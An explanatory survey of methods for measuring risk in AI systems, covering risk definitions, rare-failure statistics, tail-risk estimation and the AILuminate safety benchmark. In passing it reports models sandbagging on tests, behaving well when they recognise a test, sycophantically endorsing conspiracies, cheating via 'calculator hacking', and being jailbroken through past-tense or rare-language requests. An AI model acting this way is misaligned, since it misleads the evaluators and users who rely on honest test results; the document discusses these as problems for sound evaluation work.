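# Measuring risk in civilian AI systems: methods and frameworks for evaluation

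## What it means to measure the risk of an AI system

Measuring the risk of an AI system means estimating how much harm it may do, how often, and to whom. Developers do this before they release a chatbot, hospitals before they buy software that reads scans, and regulators before they allow driverless cars onto public roads. Some of their methods come from aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where engineers and statisticians have estimated the chance of accidents for decades. Others come from machine learning, where researchers have long ranked models by their scores on shared tests. The two kinds of methods are sometimes hard to combine, mostly because test scores measure a model's performance rather than the harm it may do to people.

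Civilian AI systems are those built, sold and used outside the armed forces. The term does not restrict the kinds of harm they could cause. A commercial chatbot is still civilian when a government institute checks whether it could help a novice build a weapon, and such checks already affect ordinary products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence produced with guidance from more than 30 countries and international bodies, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

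### Risk, hazard, exposure and harm

Risk analysts use "risk" to mean a quantity with two parts, rather than a dangerous thing, as in everyday speech. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a combination of "an event's probability of occurring and the magnitude or degree of the consequences". Those consequences can be good as well as bad, because NIST adapted its wording from a management standard in which a risk may also be an opportunity. The EU's AI Act, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) compares with the international standards, defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm together with its severity. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also prefer the harm-only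 definition, because the management standard concerns an organisation's own objectives, while the harm from AI may fall on people who have nothing to do with the developer.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone is near it. A wrong dose recommendation is a hazard, and the harm comes only if somebody takes the dose and suffers for it. Exposure is how often people meet the hazard, which analysts count in conversations, patients or (for cars) miles. Vulnerability is whatever makes the people who meet it likelier to be hurt, or hurt worse. Failing kidneys are an obvious case with drugs, and *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds education and economic conditions. (Security engineers use "vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker can exploit, so the word needs some care.)

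*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) summarizes risk as Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A driver can lower the risk of a crash injury by slowing down (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability). With a medical chatbot, different people control these factors. The developer can make wrong doses rarer, while the clinic decides which questions the chatbot may answer and which frail patients should speak to a nurse.

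Writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, a habit that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises. As a result, a table of "risk scores" may only count bad outputs, without showing how many people would encounter them or what the consequences would be.

### From an answer to an injury

Suppose a man with a bad cold asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can take. The chatbot gives the usual daily maximum but doesn't mention that many cold remedies contain the drug. This answer leads to injury only if he believes it, takes the tablets on top of his cold remedy, misses the warning on the box, and takes enough for long enough to damage his liver. He might have made the same mistake with a search engine, or with no advice at all, in which case the chatbot added nothing to his risk.

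Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy a system, writes the chain as a product of three factors. Adapted to the chatbot, it reads:

Expected harm per conversation = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

F is the event that the chatbot fails in a specified way, here by giving a wrong dose. H is the event that this failure harms the user despite all safeguards. S is the severity of the harm, measured on a scale that can be averaged, such as days of illness. The vertical bar means "given that", and E stands for an average.

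As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 2 of every 1,000 conversations about medicines, 1 in 100 of those wrong doses injures someone, and each injury causes an average of 5 days of illness. The expected harm is the product of these numbers, 0.002 × 0.01 × 5, or 0.0001 days of illness per conversation. Over 10 million such conversations, this small figure adds up to 200 injured people and 1,000 days of illness. Now suppose nobody knows what share of wrong doses cause injury, and it could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The same 20,000 wrong doses would then injure between 20 and 2,000 people, and a more precise estimate of how often the chatbot gives wrong doses would not narrow that range.

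Most published AI testing addresses the likelihood of harm, often through a proxy. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers of the most advanced models tend to stop at capability scores, which are inputs to a risk estimate, without going on to estimate the likelihood and amount of harm.

The main kinds of evidence cover different links in the chain from a system's answer to harm. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, measures the rate of wrong answers on those tasks. Red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system misbehave, can show that a bad answer is possible but gives little information about how often ordinary users will get one. In a controlled experiment, researchers compare what people decide or manage to do with the chatbot to what others do with whatever they would otherwise use. A realistic trial tests the system with people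 in a setting close to the intended one before general release. Records from systems already in use provide the number of exposures and, if someone follows up with the users, a rate of harm. Incident reports trace an injury back to the answer, usually without a count of the conversations that caused no harm. Expert estimates and risk models fill in the links that nobody has measured.

These methods can give different results for the same product. NIST (2025) ran a pilot on three chatbot applications (a meal planner, a trip planner and a guide to television series), testing each with preset prompts, with red teamers and with ordinary testers in realistic use. It scored the results from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Each application got its worst score from a different method. The meal planner did worst on the preset prompts, at 6.30, against 3.39 with red teamers and 2.80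 in realistic use. The trip planner did best on the preset prompts, at 0.72, and worst with red teamers, at 2.88. The television guide did worst with ordinary testers. The pilot was small, with only eight preset prompts for the meal planner, and the differences may depend a good deal on the choice of prompts. Even the realistic test did not measure actual harm, since NIST asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which is a question about intention.

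Srivastava's product follows from the ordinary rules of probability, but it does not show how to estimate the numbers in it, and he has not tested his wider method on a real deployment. The product also covers only harm that begins with a failure. A triage chatbot that correctly follows a clinic's rule to send mild cases home will sometimes send home a patient in the early hours of a serious infection, and a poisoner may get an accurate answer about doses. Srivastava therefore treats intended behaviour and misuse as separate paths. He also declines to turn harms such as lost dignity into numbers for averaging.

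### What exactly is under test

An AI system is a model (the trained network) together with its instructions, filters, tools, interface and users. The same model might power a general chat app and a pharmacy's app, where a drug database supplies the doses and a filter blocks questions about infants. Testing the model alone can't show whether either app is safe. In Srivastava's example, a company connects a language model with excellent scores to a tool that moves money, and reviewers treat the approval step as a formality. The possible harm is now far greater, even though the model has not changed. New instructions or a new data source can also make last year's test results irrelevant to the system now in use.

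Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. In one experiment they describe, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. The retrained models probably still had the knowledge but had become less likely to use it when a user wanted agreement. In other experiments, models have scored below their ability on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is sandbagging, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

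The risk of accidents and the risk of misuse need to be measured differently. In an accident, or malfunction, the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. In misuse, someone deliberately uses it to do harm. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. For ordinary users that is a low failure rate, and an average over typical questions describes their risk fairly well. But an attacker can keep trying phrasings until one works, then post it for others to use. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The risk of misuse also depends on what the attacker could have done without the chatbot. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that showing a model can supply a piece of information doesn't show how easily the same person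 could have found it online.

Some harms fit neither description. Bengio and colleagues use a separate category, systemic risks, for the effects of wide use, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's critical thinking. No single conversation causes these harms, so measuring the failure rate per conversation will not detect them.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. If two doctors grade the same 100 chatbot answers, and one marks 5 as dangerous while the other marks 20, the error rate depends on which doctor did the grading. Safety standards use "reliable" in a second sense, to describe a system rather than a test of it. Under the definition NIST takes from one of these standards, a reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

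Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures. A multiple-choice medical exam is a doubtful measure of whether a model gives safe medical advice, since the model can often find the right option by shortcuts and real patients do not offer four options. The exam may still be very reliable, producing the same misleading score every time. For the most serious harms, construct validity can only be partial. Nobody carries out a biological attack to check a test, as CSET notes, so evaluators measure proxies such as how long a participant takes to write a plan, which is only part of what an attack requires.

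External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the original test. A chatbot may do well on complete case descriptions in English but badly with a frightened parent who writes in Swahili and forgets to give the child's weight. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language uncommon in its training data.

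### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The gap exists partly because tests have weak construct validity, and partly because people use AI systems in more ways than any set of test questions can anticipate. A newer cause is that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over.

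In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. This is good evidence that high scores do not guarantee safe answers in practice. However, an unsafe response is a hazard, and the study did not observe whether any of these hazards led to injury.

The gap between test results and real-world use can run in either direction, so evaluators cannot apply a single correction. Bengio and colleagues find that tests tend to overstate how well a system handles real work, but tests can either overstate or understate danger. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests, looks safer than it is. A model that recites alarming facts may look more dangerous than it is if its users could have found the same facts elsewhere or cannot act on them. NIST warned in 2023 that laboratory measurements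 may differ from the risks that emerge in operation, and adds that failing to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low. The finding by Bengio and colleagues concerns general-purpose AI. The gap is probably narrower for a system with one job in a stable setting, such as software that reads one type of scan from one type of machine, but evaluators still need to check.

### Who does the testing

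Developers run most tests before release and use them to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. They have by far the best access to information, including training data, internal test results and user behaviour, and they keep much of it private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. They also have reasons to hurry. A company that delays a product for further tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and many of the harms would fall on people who are not its customers.

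The hospital that buys the product faces a different decision from the developer and has different information. It knows its patients and staff but may know little about how the developer measured risk. NIST observes that the developer often does not know how the product is used. Each needs the other's records to trace all the steps from the system's answer to a patient's injury.

Independent evaluators ought to help measure the risk of an AI system, but they can have conflicts of interest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps what each party involved in evaluation can observe and stands to gain. Academic groups, private laboratories and auditors publish scores that guide buyers and investors, and some of them earn money from the companies whose models they grade. Regulators can demand tests or disclosure, but they cannot inspect a model's abilities directly,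 so they rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and the press. Once a benchmark attracts customers and investment, developers train their models to score well on it, and it becomes a worse measure of whatever it was meant to track. Dave and colleagues built their map for a computer simulation, so it identifies these pressures but does not show how much they distort real results.

Some evaluators have proposed minimum terms for calling an evaluation independent, covering access to the model, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside. Access may be the hardest to secure, since even an auditor with no financial stake needs the developer's permission to examine anything the public cannot already use.

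## How many tests it takes to show that a harm is rare

A chatbot that refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test may still fail in use. One that fails once in every 1,000 such requests would pass this test about 59% of the time. Anyone who measures risk by counting failures has the same problem, whether the failures are bad answers, crashes or deaths, and its size is fairly simple to calculate.

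### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system fails in one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

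(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations, because some surgeons were claiming to have had no deaths or complications in keyhole surgery. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without cutting a bile duct can be 95% confident only that the rate of this injury is below about 3%.

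If 520 prompts produce no failures, the exact equation gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or 1 in 174. At that rate, about 5,700 in a million conversations with similar requests would go wrong. The true number could be as low as zero, because a chatbot that never fails would have produced the same test result. Lowering the limit to one failure per million would take about 3 million prompts with no failures.

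The bound leaves out what the tester already knew, such as the record of a similar system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge, and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when analysts use them in further calculations. One reason, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains, is that the pessimism compounds. An analyst who put a 95% bound into every factor of Srivastava's product, from failure rate to chance of injury, would get a far more pessimistic estimate than "95%" suggests.

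### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company's research arm, compares two specific possibilities. Either the system fails at some rate p, or it fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For a clean result it is

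Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, the ratio is 0.073, so a result with no failures is about 14 times more likely if the system has the lower rate. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 93% confident in the lower rate. With p at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should be only 56% confident. The difference comes from np, the number of failures the tester would expect at the higher rate. At 1% that is about five, so seeing none is surprising, while at 0.1% it is about half a failure.

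Now suppose the chatbot fails on exactly one of the 520 prompts. The higher-rate system is twice as likely to fail on that prompt, but it also has to pass the other 519. When p is 0.1%, the combined ratio is 1.54 in favour of the higher rate, which is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been for the lower rate. The two are equally strong when p is 1 in 750. Kaur concludes that above this point a clean result outweighs a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading because once p exceeds 1 in 375, one failure in 520 is itself evidence for the lower rate, since the worse system would probably have failed more often. When p is 1%, a single failure favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. Kaur mentions this reversal in the body of the paper but not in its abstract. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the system only when p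 is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the system is capable of the harmful output, which no number of clean results can disprove.

For very rare harms, Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 prompts. Setting Λ to one half and solving for p gives about 1 in 72,000. If the true rate is lower than that, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot double the odds in favour of the safer possibility. This boundary depends on the budget, on comparing p with half of p, and on requiring the odds to double. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations at OpenAI, but ten times Kaur's budget only moves the boundary to about 1 in 720,000. Doubling the odds is also a weak standard. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than a needless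 delay, and who starts from even odds, would need the tests to raise the odds to 100 to 1.

| Failure rate in question | Clean prompts to rule it out at 95% confidence | Clean prompts to favour half that rate by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

These figures are Kaur's and follow from the formulas above. Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

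### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied the same equation to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109. Then

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to complete the test. A fleet of 10,000 would need only six or seven weeks, but a company that puts 10,000 driverless cars on public roads has in effect released them before the test is complete.

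The calculation also assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100.

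Engineers knew of the difficulty long before the paper. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complains that the paper cites neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, whose work in aerospace came almost a quarter of a century earlier. The miles also have to be comparable. A software update may change p, which would make the miles driven before it weaker evidence about the car now on the road. The human benchmark also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

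### When the trials are not independent

Test designers rarely write 520 unrelated prompts. They often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, and a chatbot that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If the 520 prompts come in families of 10 and ρ is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the equivalent number is 153 and the bound is about 2%. If all the prompts in each family of 10 always gave the same result, there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would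 be nearly 6%. Kaur points out that the correction is approximate when failures are this rare and recommends modeling the clustering itself for a formal result, though both methods raise the bound.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, which Anthropic tested on 328 prompts with five answers to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. That is a rate of 4 in 328 prompts, but the risk to users depends on the rate among the 1,640 answers, which nobody can calculate from the published figures. About half the answers to one of the four prompts were bad, which suggests that answers to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

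The problem is more serious when a model recognises tests. If it behaves well whenever it suspects one, that may explain all 520 clean results, and another 5,000 prompts in the same style would add almost no evidence that the harm is rare.

### Getting more from each trial

A tester with a fixed budget can look for trials in which safe and unsafe systems behave very differently. Kaur gives an invented example of an expert campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds in favour of safety rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harm when the rate in question is 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would also break 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. Testers therefore need to know how often an attack works on acceptable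 models as well as on unsafe ones. Estimating the rate for unsafe models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and the rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate. A campaign of 100 connected attempts also counts as one trial, since each attempt depends on the last.

Testers can also count milder events, which happen more often. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To rule out higher rates than these, driverless cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash. But estimating deaths from crashes requires assuming a ratio between them, and the ratio for human drivers may not apply to driverless cars. A driverless car might avoid nearly all minor collisions but handle an overturned lorry on a motorway worse than a person would.

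When severity can be measured on a continuous scale, statisticians can estimate the probability of a severe outcome in steps. They estimate how often an outcome passes a mild threshold, then how often outcomes past that threshold pass a harsher one, and multiply. If there are four thresholds, and one in ten of the cases that reach each step passes its threshold, the worst outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000, although no step requires estimating a probability below 1 in 10. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often chatbots produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method assumes that a search can reach severe failures by way of milder ones. This works well for length, but a chatbot may go straight from a polite refusal to a complete recipe for poison.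 Eshra and colleagues also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they caution that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Making failures common on purpose

In importance sampling, testers change the conditions so that failures become frequent, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. For example, they might make other cars in a driving simulator brake suddenly 100 times as often as on real roads, then count each resulting crash as one hundredth of a crash. This requires much less simulated driving, but the accuracy of the result depends on the simulator and on the estimate of how often real drivers brake suddenly.

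Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did something similar with chatbots. They altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected its answers, and weighted every harmful answer by

P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the unsafe version)

An answer that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Such low rates matter because testing a single answer per request can miss them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but over 10,000 tries per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

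The testers need the model's weights, a reliable judge of harm, and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. Each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that to 19%. They checked their method against 10,000 direct samples, but a one-in-a-million failure would almost never appear in that many samples, so the check can't confirm estimates that low.

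Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, started with a model before and after safety training. In their main example, they trained a small model to write a password-style check that doesn't leak the secret through its timing. Usually, neither version wrote any unsafe code in 2,000 attempts, so counting could not show whether the training had helped. They then reversed the effect of the training on the model's word probabilities, and kept going past the original model until unsafe code was common. From the failures they collected there, they estimated how steeply the failure rate was changing and extended that slope back to the trained model. In 37 of 41 test cases, with rates down to about 1 in 100,000, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method assumes that the slope stays about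 the same all the way back, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

Deliberately causing failures can be dangerous outside a sealed test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives this as a reason to study extrapolation instead.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A query can be risky even if it has never yet produced a bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's probability of producing one. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and use it to predict how the highest probability, p, will rise as the number of queries grows. In their model, −ln(p) shrinks by a constant proportion with every tenfold increase in queries.

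Suppose, in an invented example, that the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. If p is this probability, −ln(p) has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 3.1 and then 2.0, so p is about 5% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could therefore expect one query in 100,000 to produce the behaviour about one time in eight, even though no tested query did so more than 1% of the time.

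Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasting from at most 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. In 34% of cases the forecast was too low, which is more dangerous than too high. Most of the forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because calculating that takes little computation, but a real answer can give the same instructions in many ways. Angell and colleagues later replaced that probability with their own estimates of the chance of any harmful answer, and predicted the worst risk on unseen queries fairly well.

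Extrapolation of this kind assumes that the test already includes queries from the extreme tail, and that people will send the same kinds of queries after release. Attackers are unlikely to do so, since they change their requests when the old ones stop working. The assumption is easier to defend for ordinary users, and Williams and colleagues tried to satisfy it by having the new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. The number of conversations still limited what they could detect. Their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour was about 0.003%, the same bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. They attribute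 most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, not to changes in what users asked.

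## Benchmarks with fixed questions

Buyers can use a safety benchmark to compare chatbots from different companies because every chatbot answers the same questions. Turning a list of harms into a published score takes several steps, and a different choice at any step can change which chatbot looks safer. AILuminate, from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a useful example because its makers have described most of these steps in detail. MLCommons grew out of a project for comparing the speed of machine-learning systems.

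### Choosing the hazards and writing the prompts

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sorts harmful answers into 12 hazard categories. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Another five are defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property and nonviolent crimes. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health, law, money or elections), count as hazards only in some products. For example, erotic fiction may be fine in an app for adults but not in one for children.

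In five of the categories, including violent crimes and self-harm, an answer fails if it enables, encourages or endorses the harm, and passes if it only describes the harm. For child sexual exploitation, an answer also fails if it describes the abuse. Advice, by contrast, passes if it carries a disclaimer, and under the standard raters do not consider whether the advice is true. The chatbot that told a man with a cold the daily maximum for paracetamol did not mention his cold remedy, but its answer would pass if it ended with "check with a pharmacist". Even a complete and correct answer would fail without such a warning. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards they do not test, and they did not design the categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

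Three contractors supplied 24,000 English prompts, 2,000 for each category. Half the prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users who ask directly. The other half imitate users who know a little about safety training and add a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither half imitates an expert attacker who adapts to each refusal. The contractors could write several variants of one prompt, so 12,000 prompts probably provide less information than 12,000 independent trials. Fifteen volunteers each checked only 30 to 50 prompts for realism.

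MLCommons randomly divided the prompts into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, while the official set, which determines the grade, stays secret.

### The judge and its errors

People cannot read 12,000 answers from every chatbot, so AILuminate combines several language models into one judge. Three human raters labelled each answer in a sample used to train the models, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons keeps the models and the rule for combining their ratings secret. A developer who had them could build the judge into a chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score, even if the chatbot still gave some unsafe answers.

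Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judge to miss as few harmful answers as possible, even though this meant marking many safe answers as harmful. They consider its mistakes the largest source of error they have observed in the scores. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) provide the best figures on such mistakes in *AILuminate Security*, for a related judge they built for a draft benchmark of deliberate attacks. They tested it on 921 items with known labels, which they had rewritten using attack techniques. It passed 17.1% of the harmful answers and failed 29.7% of the safe ones, the best balance among five candidates, one of which passed 84.8% of the harmful answers. MLCommons calls the error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

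Errors of this size can hide large differences between systems. Let v be the true share of harmful answers, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly fails. Then

share marked harmful = (1 − m)v + f(1 − v)

With Goel and colleagues' figures, a chatbot that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would appear to do so 30.2% of the time, and one that gives them 5% of the time would appear to do so 32.4% of the time.

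An analyst who knows m and f can solve this equation for v, but only if the judge makes the same errors on the new answers as on the ones used to test it. In this case, the judge's error rates changed. On ordinary prompts without attacks, it marked only about 20% of answers from 39 systems as harmful, so if it had still wrongly failed 29.7% of the safe answers, the true share of harmful answers would have to be negative. Accuracy also depends on the task. On a narrow set of prompts about pictures, all following the pattern "Should I drink this?" or "I am going to drink this", a judge based on the same model missed 5.5% of harmful answers and wrongly failed 9.0% of safe ones.

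### From score to grade

The score is the percentage of answers that the judge marks as harmful. MLCommons divides it by a reference score. To set the reference, it takes the two open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that do best on the benchmark, and uses the worse of their two scores. The last column of the table assumes a reference score of 4%.

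| Grade | Rule | Share marked harmful if the reference scores 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers marked harmful | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Above 0.1%, up to 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between 2% and 6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | From 6% to just under 12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 12% or more |

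All of these grades except Excellent depend on how a chatbot compares with the best small open models available at the time. If those models improve, an unchanged chatbot may drop from Good to Fair.

Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right in arguing that the judge's errors do little damage to the grades because they affect the reference system too. Suppose the reference gives harmful answers 2% of the time and another chatbot 6%, so the second should be graded Poor. If the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, their scores will be 11.8% and 15.4%. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.3, and the second chatbot gets a Good. False alarms also set a minimum score, so even a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer could get an Excellent only if the judge wrongly failed no more than one in 1,000 of its answers.

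The first published results, in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, covered 15 systems that are now several generations old. Four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Either imperfect chatbots or a judge with many false alarms could explain why none was rated Excellent.

MLCommons wanted a single overall grade that could help non-specialists decide whether to buy or release a system, but it warns that a high grade does not mean a system is free of risk and that the margin of error can span more than one grade. A buyer choosing between a system graded Good and one graded Fair should therefore look at the underlying scores before paying more for the higher grade.

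### What 210 benchmarks have in common

Many of AILuminate's limits are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks that their designers had defined in advance. Another 33 look for new forms of a known risk, such as an unfamiliar way around a chatbot's safeguards, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. Because 68% use single exchanges, they cannot detect a chatbot that gives in after prolonged pleading.

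In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Such a rate counts a defamatory sentence and a workable recipe for nerve gas as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of these base their levels on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise reading the counts as trends rather than exact figures.

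### Weighting failures by what people ask

A benchmark with 1,000 prompts in every category shows how a chatbot responds to each kind of request, but not how often users make such requests. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The paper applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Its main table gives 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the formula produces about 0.0015 and 0.009 from the listed inputs. An appendix swaps the two refusal rates, which may explain the discrepancy. The table below shows the results with each version of the refusal rates, per million queries.

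| Category | Share of real queries | Refusal rate in main table | Unrefused per million | Refusal rate in appendix | Unrefused per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 11 | 97.8% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 95.1% | 69 | 95.1% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 1,533 | 84.8% | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 9,014 | 80.6% | 11,504 |

The error matters because the printed figures make violence look like the most frequent problem. With either set of refusal rates, sexual content is six to ten times as frequent as violence, although the model refuses the two at similar rates.

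The weighting assumes that the model would refuse real queries as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. This is doubtful because contractors and researchers write prompts to be clearly harmful, while real requests are often milder. The weighting also counts every query the model doesn't refuse as an exposure to harm, even when the model replies kindly and sensibly to someone who mentions hurting themselves. Nor does it account for severity, and the 11 self-harm cases may well matter more than the 11,504 sexual ones.

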